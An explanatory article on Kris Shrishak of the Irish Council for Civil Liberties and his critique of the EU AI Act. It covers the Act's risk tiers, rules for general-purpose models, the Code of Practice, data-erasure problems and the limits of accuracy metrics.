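# Kris Shrishak on enforcing the EU AI Act and regulating general-purpose AI

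## Who is Kris Shrishak, and what does the AI Act require?

Kris Shrishak is a cryptographer by training and a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, where he leads work on the European Union's AI Act. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions start to apply in stages over several years. Since 2022, Shrishak has written letters, opinion pieces and submissions about the Act, many of them on whether anyone will be able to enforce it against companies.

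### From cryptography to policy

Shrishak earned a bachelor's degree in electronics and communication engineering from Anna University in India in 2014, a master's in electrical engineering from TU Delft in 2016 and a doctorate in computer science from TU Darmstadt in 2021. At Darmstadt he worked on applied cryptography and the security of internet infrastructure. He specialises in cryptography that lets people compute on encrypted data or prove that they hold information without revealing it. According to his profile at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, such tools "could be beneficial" but carry risks that researchers have not studied enough.

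He was first a technology fellow at ICCL, according to an early speaker biography from the conference organiser GRC World Forums. By 2024 he was a senior fellow in ICCL's Enforce unit, according to *Kris Shrishak*, a speaker's note from an event held by the law firm Mayer Brown. He was still a senior fellow in October 2025, when he urged an Irish parliamentary committee to push for an independent National AI Office, according to The Irish Times' *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears* (2025). Beyond the AI Act, he also leads ICCL's work on the Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for defective products, and on the European Health Data Space, according to IHREC, Ireland's statutory human rights and equality commission.

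Enforce is the digital rights unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), and ICCL's *Media Centre* names Johnny Ryan as the unit's director. ICCL set it up to "investigate, litigate and advocate", according to Irish Legal News' *New ICCL unit to take on Big Tech*, and the unit already had cases running in four countries and at the EU's Court of Justice when it launched. The unit's ICCL page lists its targets as technology firms, their standards bodies and "enforcers that fail to act against them". The page also says 16 months of ICCL pressure led to the European Commission's decision to monitor every big case under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is ICCL's own account of its success, but it explains a good deal about what Shrishak looks for in a new law.

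He publishes mostly in outlets that people in Brussels read, including Euractiv, Euronews, EUobserver and Tech Policy Press, and has also written for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. His first piece on general-purpose AI, co-written for Euractiv, appeared in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

### What the Act regulates

Many of the Act's rules depend on whether an organisation is a provider or a deployer. A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The Act also distinguishes models from systems. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a general-purpose model can be an essential part of a system but becomes one only when somebody adds further components, such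 as an interface. A chatbot and the model behind it therefore fall under different rules, even if one company makes both.

The AI Act's rules for AI systems depend on how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts uses into four levels of risk, and most systems fall into the lowest, where the Act imposes few requirements.

The top tier consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine for a breach is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

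Below the bans come high-risk systems, which carry the heaviest continuing duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or is such a product itself. It can also be high-risk because of where people use it. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation
- critical infrastructure
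- education
- employment
- access to essential services, such as benefits and credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging, give deployers usable instructions, design for human oversight, and reach adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Breaching these requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

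Before selling a system, the provider must establish that it meets these requirements, which the Act calls conformity assessment. For products, the assessment follows the procedure in the relevant product law. For systems in the areas listed in Annex III, the provider usually does the assessment alone. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act in July 2026, confirm that biometric systems are the only ones on that list that an outside assessor can assess. A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls in a listed area. The system is then exempt from most of the duties, provided that the provider documents its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database. Listed systems that profile people cannot use this exemption.

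Transparency duties apply to some systems whether or not they are high-risk. Chatbot providers must ensure that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative tools must mark their output in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes and disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

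The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models because a model that can write code, summarise case law and rank job applicants has no single use that would determine its risk level. All providers of these models must keep documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), and the European Commission can add other models. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act, providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model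 secure.

### Who supervises what

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Member states enforce the rules for most AI systems. Each must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves and oversees the outside assessors (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The market surveillance authority's powers look strong on paper. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they extend to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code.

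The division of supervision between the EU and national authorities changed in July 2026. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain in charge in some exceptions, including critical infrastructure, regulated products and the police. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that the EU's own institutions use.

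### From legal duty to daily practice

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a provider must examine its data for bias, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. Harmonised standards, which the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write, are supposed to supply these details. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. Lawmakers gave delays to the standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

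Codes of practice serve a similar purpose but have less legal force. One from July 2025 covers general-purpose models, and another from June 2026 covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed the second by the time enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). If the Commission has judged a code adequate, providers can use it to show that they comply. But signing does not create a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council spelled out in the 2026 amendment.

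The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for two. The deadline for older general-purpose models comes from *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, and the 2030 date comes from the amendment itself.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; AI literacy duty |
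| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement for general-purpose models, prohibitions and transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking for generative tools already on the market before August 2026 |
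| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the Annex III areas (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

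Suppose a software company in Dublin sells an employer in Cork a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and the tool runs on an American developer's large language model. All three organisations have duties under the Act, but they do not all answer to the same regulator.

The American developer, as the provider of a general-purpose model, must produce the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary. If its model is powerful enough, it must also meet the systemic-risk duties. The EU AI Office supervises the developer. All of this applies regardless of what the Dublin company does with the model.

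The Dublin company is the provider of a high-risk system, since recruitment is on the Annex III list. It cannot use the low-risk exemption, because ranking applicants involves profiling them. So it must identify and test for ways the tool could go wrong, such as marking down applicants with career breaks. It must also write the documentation and instructions, and make sure a recruiter can overrule the ranking. It then assesses its own conformity, with no outside examiner. Its regulator is the Irish market surveillance authority.

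The Dublin company did not train the model, and only the American developer can tell it some of what it needs to know about the training data. Article 25 therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the developer will supply, so that the Dublin company can meet its obligations in full. This applies even if the developer gives the model away under an open-source licence. The July 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The AI Office has also opened a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider.

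The employer in Cork is a deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and ensure that its input data are relevant and representative. A public body would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the tool. The employer, too, answers to the Irish authority.

Small changes to the example would change who is responsible for what. If the American developer also sold the screening tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, while national authorities would still supervise the employer. If the employer used a general chatbot to rank applicants instead of specialist software, it could become the provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the chatbot's purpose. The chatbot's maker would then have to help the employer comply, unless the maker had clearly specified that nobody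 should turn its product into a high-risk system.

As of December 2026, the developer's duties are the main ones in this example that a regulator can enforce. The high-risk duties of the Dublin company and the employer start on 2 December 2027. But if the company puts its product on the market before that date and does not significantly change the design afterwards, it can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements. The law sets a final deadline, in August 2030, only for tools intended for public authorities.

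Shrishak's main argument is that this arrangement relies too heavily on the companies it is supposed to control. The companies largely judge whether the rules apply to them and whether they comply, and technical standards determine much of what the rules mean. He argues that regulators have too little power and money to check on them.

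## How does he think general-purpose AI should be regulated?

Shrishak wants the companies that develop general-purpose models to have their own binding duties, with penalties for breaches and an outside assessment before release. He has also called for a ban on training with personal data or copyrighted work without consent. The Act as adopted includes the binding duties and penalties, but not the outside assessment or the consent rule.

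### The loophole in the 2021 proposal

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal borrowed the concept of "intended purpose", the use for which a provider intends its system, from EU product safety law. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* points out that the concept fits badly with products such as ChatGPT because they have no specific purpose. Their developers could therefore escape the main requirements of the original proposal.

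On 27 October 2021, seven months before his first op-ed on the subject, Shrishak raised a closely related problem in a letter he wrote with Johnny Ryan to Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs leading the European Parliament's work on the Act. ICCL published the letter as *A serious loophole in Europe’s draft AI Regulation?* (2021). They criticised the draft's definition of an AI system, which covered software that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". They argued that a system with indeterminate uses has no given set of objectives and might fall outside the law altogether. They had in mind GPT-3, OpenAI's text model of 2020, which they said had propagated extremist content. They also objected to the words "human-defined", because a passenger gives a self-driving car its destination but the car's software sets other objectives along the way, such as avoiding a collision.

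Ryan and Shrishak asked Parliament to delete the phrase. They also wanted an external body to assess systems with indeterminate uses before deployment, covering every foreseeable use and misuse, so that a provider could not just pick the lowest risk category. Those foreseeable uses would then go into the Act's public database. In the same letter, they argued that several low-risk systems may create a high risk when they interact, but that the draft treated each system separately.

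The argument about the definition is the weaker part of the letter, since one could reply that producing text is itself an objective that humans gave GPT-3. But the case for an outside assessment does not depend on that argument, because even a model that clearly counted as an AI system would have avoided the high-risk rules if its provider named no high-risk use. ICCL followed up in November with detailed amendments, which it said fixed the proposal's scope but not the problems in its basic framework.

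By May 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, had added an article on general-purpose AI to its draft. Shrishak and Uuk (2022), in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, argued that it still failed to address the harms. Risto Uuk was a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technology. The two opened with a large language model that Meta had just released to researchers. Meta admitted that the model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes, yet the draft placed all responsibility for safety on "users", its word for the organisations the Act now calls deployers. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed its own amendments.

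Shrishak gives a clearer example of the problem in *Not regulating AI should be out of the question* (November 2023). A healthcare provider offers patients a chatbot that runs on somebody else's general-purpose system, and the chatbot gives out false information that harms their health. The law may oblige the provider to fix it, but the provider has no access to the training data or the other information it would need to do so.

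### The 2023 fight over self-regulation

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position with rules for the models behind such products. Spain, which then chaired the Council, revised those rules in the autumn. A deal looked close until France, Germany and Italy objected on 9 November.

According to Shrishak, France and Germany feared being left behind and wanted European companies to compete with American ones. Germany was supporting Aleph Alpha, which had just raised more than $500 million, and France was backing Mistral, whose public affairs representative, Cédric O, had recently been the French digital minister. Shrishak was describing the motives of governments he opposed, but he took their aim of helping European companies compete seriously. He supported public money for computing infrastructure, "sandboxes" where start-ups could test their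 products, and open models such as BLOOM, which the French government had partly financed.

He objected that exempting developers would help a few start-ups at the expense of the many small companies that build on their models. He cited the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 such firms and had asked lawmakers not to place an undue burden on them. He also pointed to a model that Mistral put online that September without any moderation mechanism. Within days, he wrote, people had shown that it would give detailed instructions for ethnic cleansing.

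The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Shrishak responded on 22 November in *Regression to self-regulation means the EU AI Act will fail* (2023). He described the plan as the latest in a series of concessions. The Commission had relied on companies' self-assessment from the start, and Parliament and the Council had then let companies decide whether their own systems were high-risk. Now the governments wanted a code with no sanctions. He asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it.

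His main argument was that without penalties, a developer that spends money on testing and fixing its model only adds to its costs, while a competitor that spends nothing gets a poorly tested product to market sooner. As evidence that technology companies do not restrain themselves, he cited the online advertising industry's neglect of data protection and the disclosures of Facebook whistleblowers.

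One objection is that customers might prefer the tested product. Shrishak came close to making this point a week earlier, when he asked whether other EU companies would want to buy AI that failed safety standards. His argument works only if buyers cannot tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, and his healthcare example suggests that they often cannot.

He also warned that the plan might encourage "innovation" in getting around rules, as in the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The comparison does not quite fit voluntary codes, because emissions limits were binding law, with penalties. The scandal better illustrates the weakness of tests that a company can prepare for, so it gives more support to the independent assessment he had asked for in 2021.

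Despite the three governments' opposition, the political agreement of 8 December 2023 put binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Kutterer (2024) examined the agreement soon afterwards in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. Article 53 sets duties for all these developers, Article 55 adds more for those whose models have systemic risk, and the Commission can fine companies that break either. The outcome was therefore much better than Shrishak feared on the point that worried him most in November 2023.

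The deal left other problems he had complained about. Developers evaluate their own models, and below the systemic-risk level they have few duties once a model is on the market. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, notes that these developers don't have to monitor their models or report serious incidents. They and the companies that build on their models also don't have to tell each other about such incidents. If the healthcare provider in Shrishak's example had built its chatbot on a smaller model, it would get documentation from the developer but perhaps little help when something went wrong. The developer of a free, open-source model without systemic risk has only the duties on copyright and the training summary, and could still release the model with no safeguards, as Mistral did in 2023.

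### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail of these duties to the voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts led four working groups and began drafting in September 2024.

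Shrishak has published little on the Code or the lobbying around it, and neither he nor ICCL signed the main civil society letter against its third draft. But the dispute over that draft centered on a question he and Uuk had raised in 2022, which was how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and everyone else.

The chairs of the working groups presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March 2025. It required developers of the most capable models to assess only four kinds of risk:

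- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation

Everything else was optional, including discrimination (which earlier drafts had made compulsory), privacy, child sexual abuse material, major accidents and threats to democratic processes. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) criticised the change in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Two of them belonged to the group drafting the Code, and the third, Laura Caroli, had helped write the Act as a parliamentary staffer. They used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example. Its reported training compute was below the Act's threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it as a systemic risk. DeepSeek could then sign the Code and never examine whether R1 discriminates.

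The civil society letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, answered the three main arguments made by supporters of the draft. The first was that many companies already had safety frameworks, so a Code close to these would make compliance easy. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights or child abuse material. The second argument was that harm to rights arises in finished products, so the companies that sell the products should deal with it. The signatories answered that the Act requires model developers to assess systemic risks regardless of anyone else's duties, and that rights risks depend partly on how a developer trains and fine-tunes its model. The third argument was that, legally, a systemic risk must come from a model's unusually advanced capabilities. The signatories, along with the MEPs and officials who had negotiated the Act,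 thought a model's wide reach could be enough.

The second exchange matters most for Shrishak's position, because a company that builds on a model, like the healthcare provider in his example, can do little to solve a problem the developer never looked for.

Campaigners blamed lobbying for the weaker draft. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate influence, reported that large technology firms had "structural advantages" from early in the process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accuses the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. Access alone does not prove that the companies changed the text, and industry was also unhappy with the result.

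The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Andrews reported the reactions in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Benifei said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but developers had also won "important concessions". He and four other MEPs complained of weaker rules on risk assessment and last-minute cuts to public transparency. They also said most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association said the text was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

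More than twenty companies signed the code of practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta must still meet its legal duties under the Act and show in some other way that it does so, whereas the plan of November 2023 would have required nothing further of it after it refused.

### A kinder verdict from Uuk

Uuk, Shrishak's former co-author, now gives the EU more credit. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) responds to critics who say that ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators and proved the law obsolete. He agrees that the 2021 proposal had a gap, and says the Future of Life Institute pointed it out in a public consultation that August. But he thinks lawmakers then responded as they should have. Slovenia, chairing the Council, suggested separate treatment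 for general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. France developed the idea in 2022, the member states agreed on some duties late that year, and Parliament added a tiered system in 2023. In his view, ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore".

Uuk also defends leaving the details to a Code, because the Commission can update a Code without amending the law. Shrishak's 2023 objection to codes does not really address this argument, since he was criticizing a code not backed by law.

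Uuk's history, however, goes straight from Parliament's position in June 2023 to the deal in December. It leaves out an attempt in between by three of the largest member states to replace binding duties with self-regulation. The Act did adapt, but it came close to being weakened instead. Uuk is also not a neutral judge, because he helped to shape these provisions at the Future of Life Institute. He says himself that the real test is whether the Commission uses its powers, which it has had only since August 2026.

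### Training data and personal data

Shrishak disagrees with the EU more fundamentally over data, because he questions whether AI needs so much of it. In *There is more to AI than data-hungry AI*, published on his website in February 2022, he wrote that the Commission was drafting several laws on the assumption that more data always helps. He thought the variety of the data and the context in which they were collected mattered more than their quantity. He cited research in which a model's performance improved only linearly as the number of training examples grew exponentially.

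He also argued that smaller firms could compete if the EU encouraged methods that need less data. A single training run for a large model could cost more than $2 million even after another team had found the best settings, and finding those settings might take a thousand trial versions. Only companies such as Facebook, Google and OpenAI could afford that. Using less data would also shrink the carbon footprint and make it easier for developers to respect the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need.

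The point about cost was good, but he described the benefits of data-hungry models as "marginal gains in performance" nine months before ChatGPT came out, and that description now looks wrong.

Shrishak's *What can the EU learn from China's generative AI regulation* (May 2023) recommended two rules from a Chinese draft, which barred developers from training on personal data without consent or on data that infringed intellectual property. The EU draft required only a summary of the copyrighted training data, so authors would have to sue, and it added nothing to the GDPR on personal data. He did not recommend the Chinese approach as a whole, and warned that Chinese systems would describe the oppression of Uyghurs as a fight against terrorism. He did not explain how a developer could get consent from everyone whose name appears on the web. A strict consent rule would stop most scraping, which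 may be what he intended.

He sets out the technical side of his case in two reports for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The German federal authority requested the reports, and he finished them in March 2024, but the Board published them only in January 2025. One, *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* (Shrishak, 2025), covers ways to evaluate bias, and the other covers a person's right to have data corrected or erased. In both, he gives his views as an outside expert, which the Board does not necessarily share.

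Erasure is hard because models memorise some of their training data. Deleting a person's record from the dataset doesn't remove its influence on the model, and Shrishak explains that nobody knows exactly how a given record changes a deep neural network. Training proceeds in small steps, each building on the one before, so an early record affects everything that follows. The sure remedy is to delete the model and retrain it without the record. This is very expensive for a large model and is possible only if the developer still has the data.

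The best-known alternative has to be set up before training. The developer divides the dataset into parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one of them. It trains on each shard separately and combines the results. When someone asks for erasure, the developer removes the record and retrains only on the shard that held it. With ten equal shards, that means repeating about a tenth of the work. Developers can save more work by grouping the records that people are most likely to want erased. Shrishak describes all such methods as early-stage research, and this one is little help to a developer that has already trained its model in the usual way. His findings therefore strengthen the case for settling data protection questions before training starts.

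ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* (April 2025), an article with no named author, took up some of the same concerns. It examined a chatbot, built on Anthropic's model Claude, that the European Parliament had opened to the public for questions about its historical archive. ICCL obtained internal documents and found that Parliament had tested the chatbot with thirty questions in French. Asked about the first president of the European Commission, Claude had answered "Robert Schuman 7", probably the address of a Brussels café. Parliament had tested no alternative to large language models and had done no risk assessment or data protection impact assessment. It had instead relied on Anthropic's statements about how the company trains Claude to respect privacy and human rights.

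The café example is memorable, but ICCL gives no overall error rate, and the models in the test date from 2024. The missing assessments are the more serious finding. They also complicate the argument that users carry too much of the burden, because Parliament was the user and had not done the checks it could have done.

EU lawmakers may now move further from the consent rule that Shrishak wanted. In a package separate from the July 2026 AI Act amendment, the Commission has proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR. The article would let AI companies use personal data without consent on the basis of "legitimate interest", when the company's interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. Companies would have to apply extra safeguards and give people an unconditional right to object, according to IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training*.

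CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) supports the change because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European developers. The EU's data protection authorities said in a joint opinion of February 2026 that the change was unnecessary, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes the privacy campaigner Max Schrems as saying that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. In late September 2026, the change was still a proposal.

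## Why does he distrust self-assessment, standards and incident reports?

In February 2022, Shrishak and Johnny Ryan wrote to the European Commission about how the Act would work once products were on the market. Their letter, ICCL's *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022), objected that the draft relied on providers to declare whether their own systems were high-risk, manage the risks themselves and tell the authorities when something went wrong.

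The Commission favoured internal checks before sale because AI was changing fast and expertise for auditing it was "only now being accumulated". It thought these checks, backed by strong enforcement afterwards, would be a reasonable start. Shrishak and Ryan answered that the proposal contained no strong enforcement. They also doubted the internal checks, because online advertising companies had widely neglected the impact assessments that the GDPR requires them to carry out themselves.

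### Who decides that a system is high-risk?

Under the 2021 proposal, any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, and the provider only had to check whether its system's use was listed. Parliament and the Council then added the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. Shrishak said in November 2023 that companies could now "decide whether to be regulated or not".

To qualify under Article 6 of the final Act, a system must also do one of four things:

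- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment
- prepare for an assessment in one of the listed areas

Recruitment software shows how much discretion this leaves developers. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format performs a narrow procedural task, so it is probably exempt, unlike the Dublin company's tool for ranking applicants. The developer of a tool that writes a short summary of each CV for the recruiter could call that preparation, although an applicant might miss out on an interview if the summary omits a relevant job. The developer is the first to decide whether the tool is high-risk, and it saves a lot of money by deciding that it isn't.

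Shrishak's phrase is still too strong for the final text. The provider must show its documented reasoning to an authority on request. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules faces a fine. His objection therefore holds mainly when no authority checks the company's initial decision.

The duty to register exempt systems makes them easier to check. In 2022, Shrishak and Ryan asked for every provider of an AI system to register publicly, including those that did not consider their systems high-risk. The Act requires registration from a provider that claims the exemption, but not from one that decides its product falls outside the listed areas altogether. The public also cannot see the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control.

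Even this partial win was in doubt during the negotiations on the 2026 amendment. The Commission had proposed dropping registration for exempt systems, but Parliament reinstated it, according to the data protection consultancy The DPO Centre. The amendment kept the basic test but removed machinery from the Act's direct application, Mondaq reports. The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classification, including borderline cases, and began consulting on a draft only on 19 May, according to Your AI Reference.

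Academic lawyers Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung share the broader worry, arguing in *The European Union's AI Act* that many of the Act's key provisions leave critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective means of redress.

### What counts as AI, and what the Act bans

A provider avoids these questions if its product is not an AI system. The legal definition depends largely on whether the system "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, and ICCL criticised them the same week in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

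ICCL's main example was logistic regression, an old statistical method that adds up weighted factors, such as income and missed payments, to estimate how likely an outcome is. The guidelines exclude methods for improving mathematical optimisation from the definition, and list logistic regression among them. ICCL argued that this exclusion applies only when the method is used for optimisation. Three paragraphs later, the guidelines distinguish between optimising how a system functions and adjusting the model it uses to make decisions. A public body that uses logistic regression to decide who qualifies for benefits is doing the latter, so on ICCL's reading the definition covers its system.

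ICCL also found that the guidelines contradict Recital 12 of the Act, which says that the capacity to infer takes a system beyond "basic data processing". The guidelines accept that some optimisation methods can infer but still class them as basic data processing, and they treat many years of use as one sign that a method belongs in that category. ICCL called this reasoning "bizarre". It is hard to defend, because the age of a method does not reduce the harm to a person who is wrongly refused a benefit.

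A wide definition would also put little burden on most companies because, as the law firm Burges Salmon points out, the guidelines accept that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Business lawyers criticised the guidelines for other reasons. Linklaters complained that they barely explain what a "logic-based" approach is, when all computer programs use logic. According to Matheson, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Until it does, the provider of an old-fashioned scoring system can argue that the Act doesn't cover it.

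The consultation before these guidelines also covered the practices prohibited by Article 5. Besides social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition, the Act restricts predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religion. It also bars the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The newest ban, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, covers systems intended to generate such material and, according to Mondaq, systems without adequate technical safeguards against generating it.

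Shrishak was most interested in the first two prohibitions, on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The first covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The second covers systems that distort a person's behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

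In *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act*, Shrishak (2024) asked the Commission to treat two common technologies as prohibited. The first was behavioural advertising. ICCL had found advertising systems that labelled people with codes for "depression", "gambling", "bankruptcy" and "incest & abuse", and he wrote that gambling companies use such systems to lure addicts back. The second was recommender systems that exploit vulnerabilities. He cited TikTok's internal studies, which found that its system interfered with sleep and schoolwork, and a 2016 Facebook document reporting that 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools.

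The gambling example and the evidence about children on TikTok fit the legal test well, but his Grindr example does not. A conservative group used data from the dating app to expose a Catholic priest, who then lost his post. The harm was serious, but it came from surveillance and disclosure, not from a system distorting the priest's own choices. Recital 29 is a bigger obstacle, because it says common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative. ICCL can reply that much behavioural advertising is unlawful, and its 2022 letter cited a Belgian ruling against the industry's consent pop-ups. But that is a case for enforcing the GDPR, and it does not show that the AI Act bans behavioural advertising as a whole.

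### Why accuracy can mislead

On 8 March 2022, ICCL announced that it had told the Commission and lawmakers about two errors in the draft AI Act. It called the errors unintended and easy to correct. The notice, *Technical errors in the AI Act* (ICCL, 2022), doesn't identify them but refers readers to a table of corrections. In *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, Shrishak (2023) later identified one as the draft's reliance on accuracy to measure performance.

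In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of cases a system classifies correctly. If 10 of 1,000 benefit claimants are fraudsters, a system that flags nobody is 99 percent accurate because it is right about the other 990, but it catches no fraud.

Now suppose a second system catches 9 of the 10 fraudsters but also flags 50 honest people. Its accuracy is lower, at 94.9 percent, but its recall, the share of fraudsters it catches, is 90 percent, against zero for the first system. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fraudsters, is only about 15 percent. That may be acceptable if the 50 honest people only get a quick phone call from an official, but probably isn't if the office stops their payments.

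Shrishak gave the example of cancer diagnosis, where a highly accurate system could still miss many patients who have the disease. Before the Commission drafted the law, its expert group on AI had warned that accuracy "might not be the most appropriate" metric for every application, according to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023).

The narrow definition also applies only to systems that sort things into categories, so some machine learning experts feared that systems built with other methods would escape the accuracy requirement. The blog post *AI Comedy of Errors* calls this a misunderstanding that standards could clear up by translating the law's everyday language into suitable measures for each technology.

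The same post shows why even good metrics need careful interpretation. Its example is a hypothetical filter that catches 98 percent of hateful comments and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. On a platform with a million comments a day, of which 1 percent are hateful, the filter catches 9,800 hateful comments and misses 200, but it also flags 9,900 harmless ones, so about half of what it flags is harmless. If only one comment in 100,000 is hateful, nearly everything the same filter flags is harmless. A provider's test results may therefore be of little use in predicting how a system will perform for a particular customer.

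### Who writes the standards?

The Commission largely accepted the criticism. On 22 May 2023, it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, and told them to take accuracy to mean a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. Shrishak called this "a step in the right direction", though he still found the word "accuracy" misleading. The final Act refers to accuracy "metrics" in the plural, and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) interprets this as covering performance in the broader sense.

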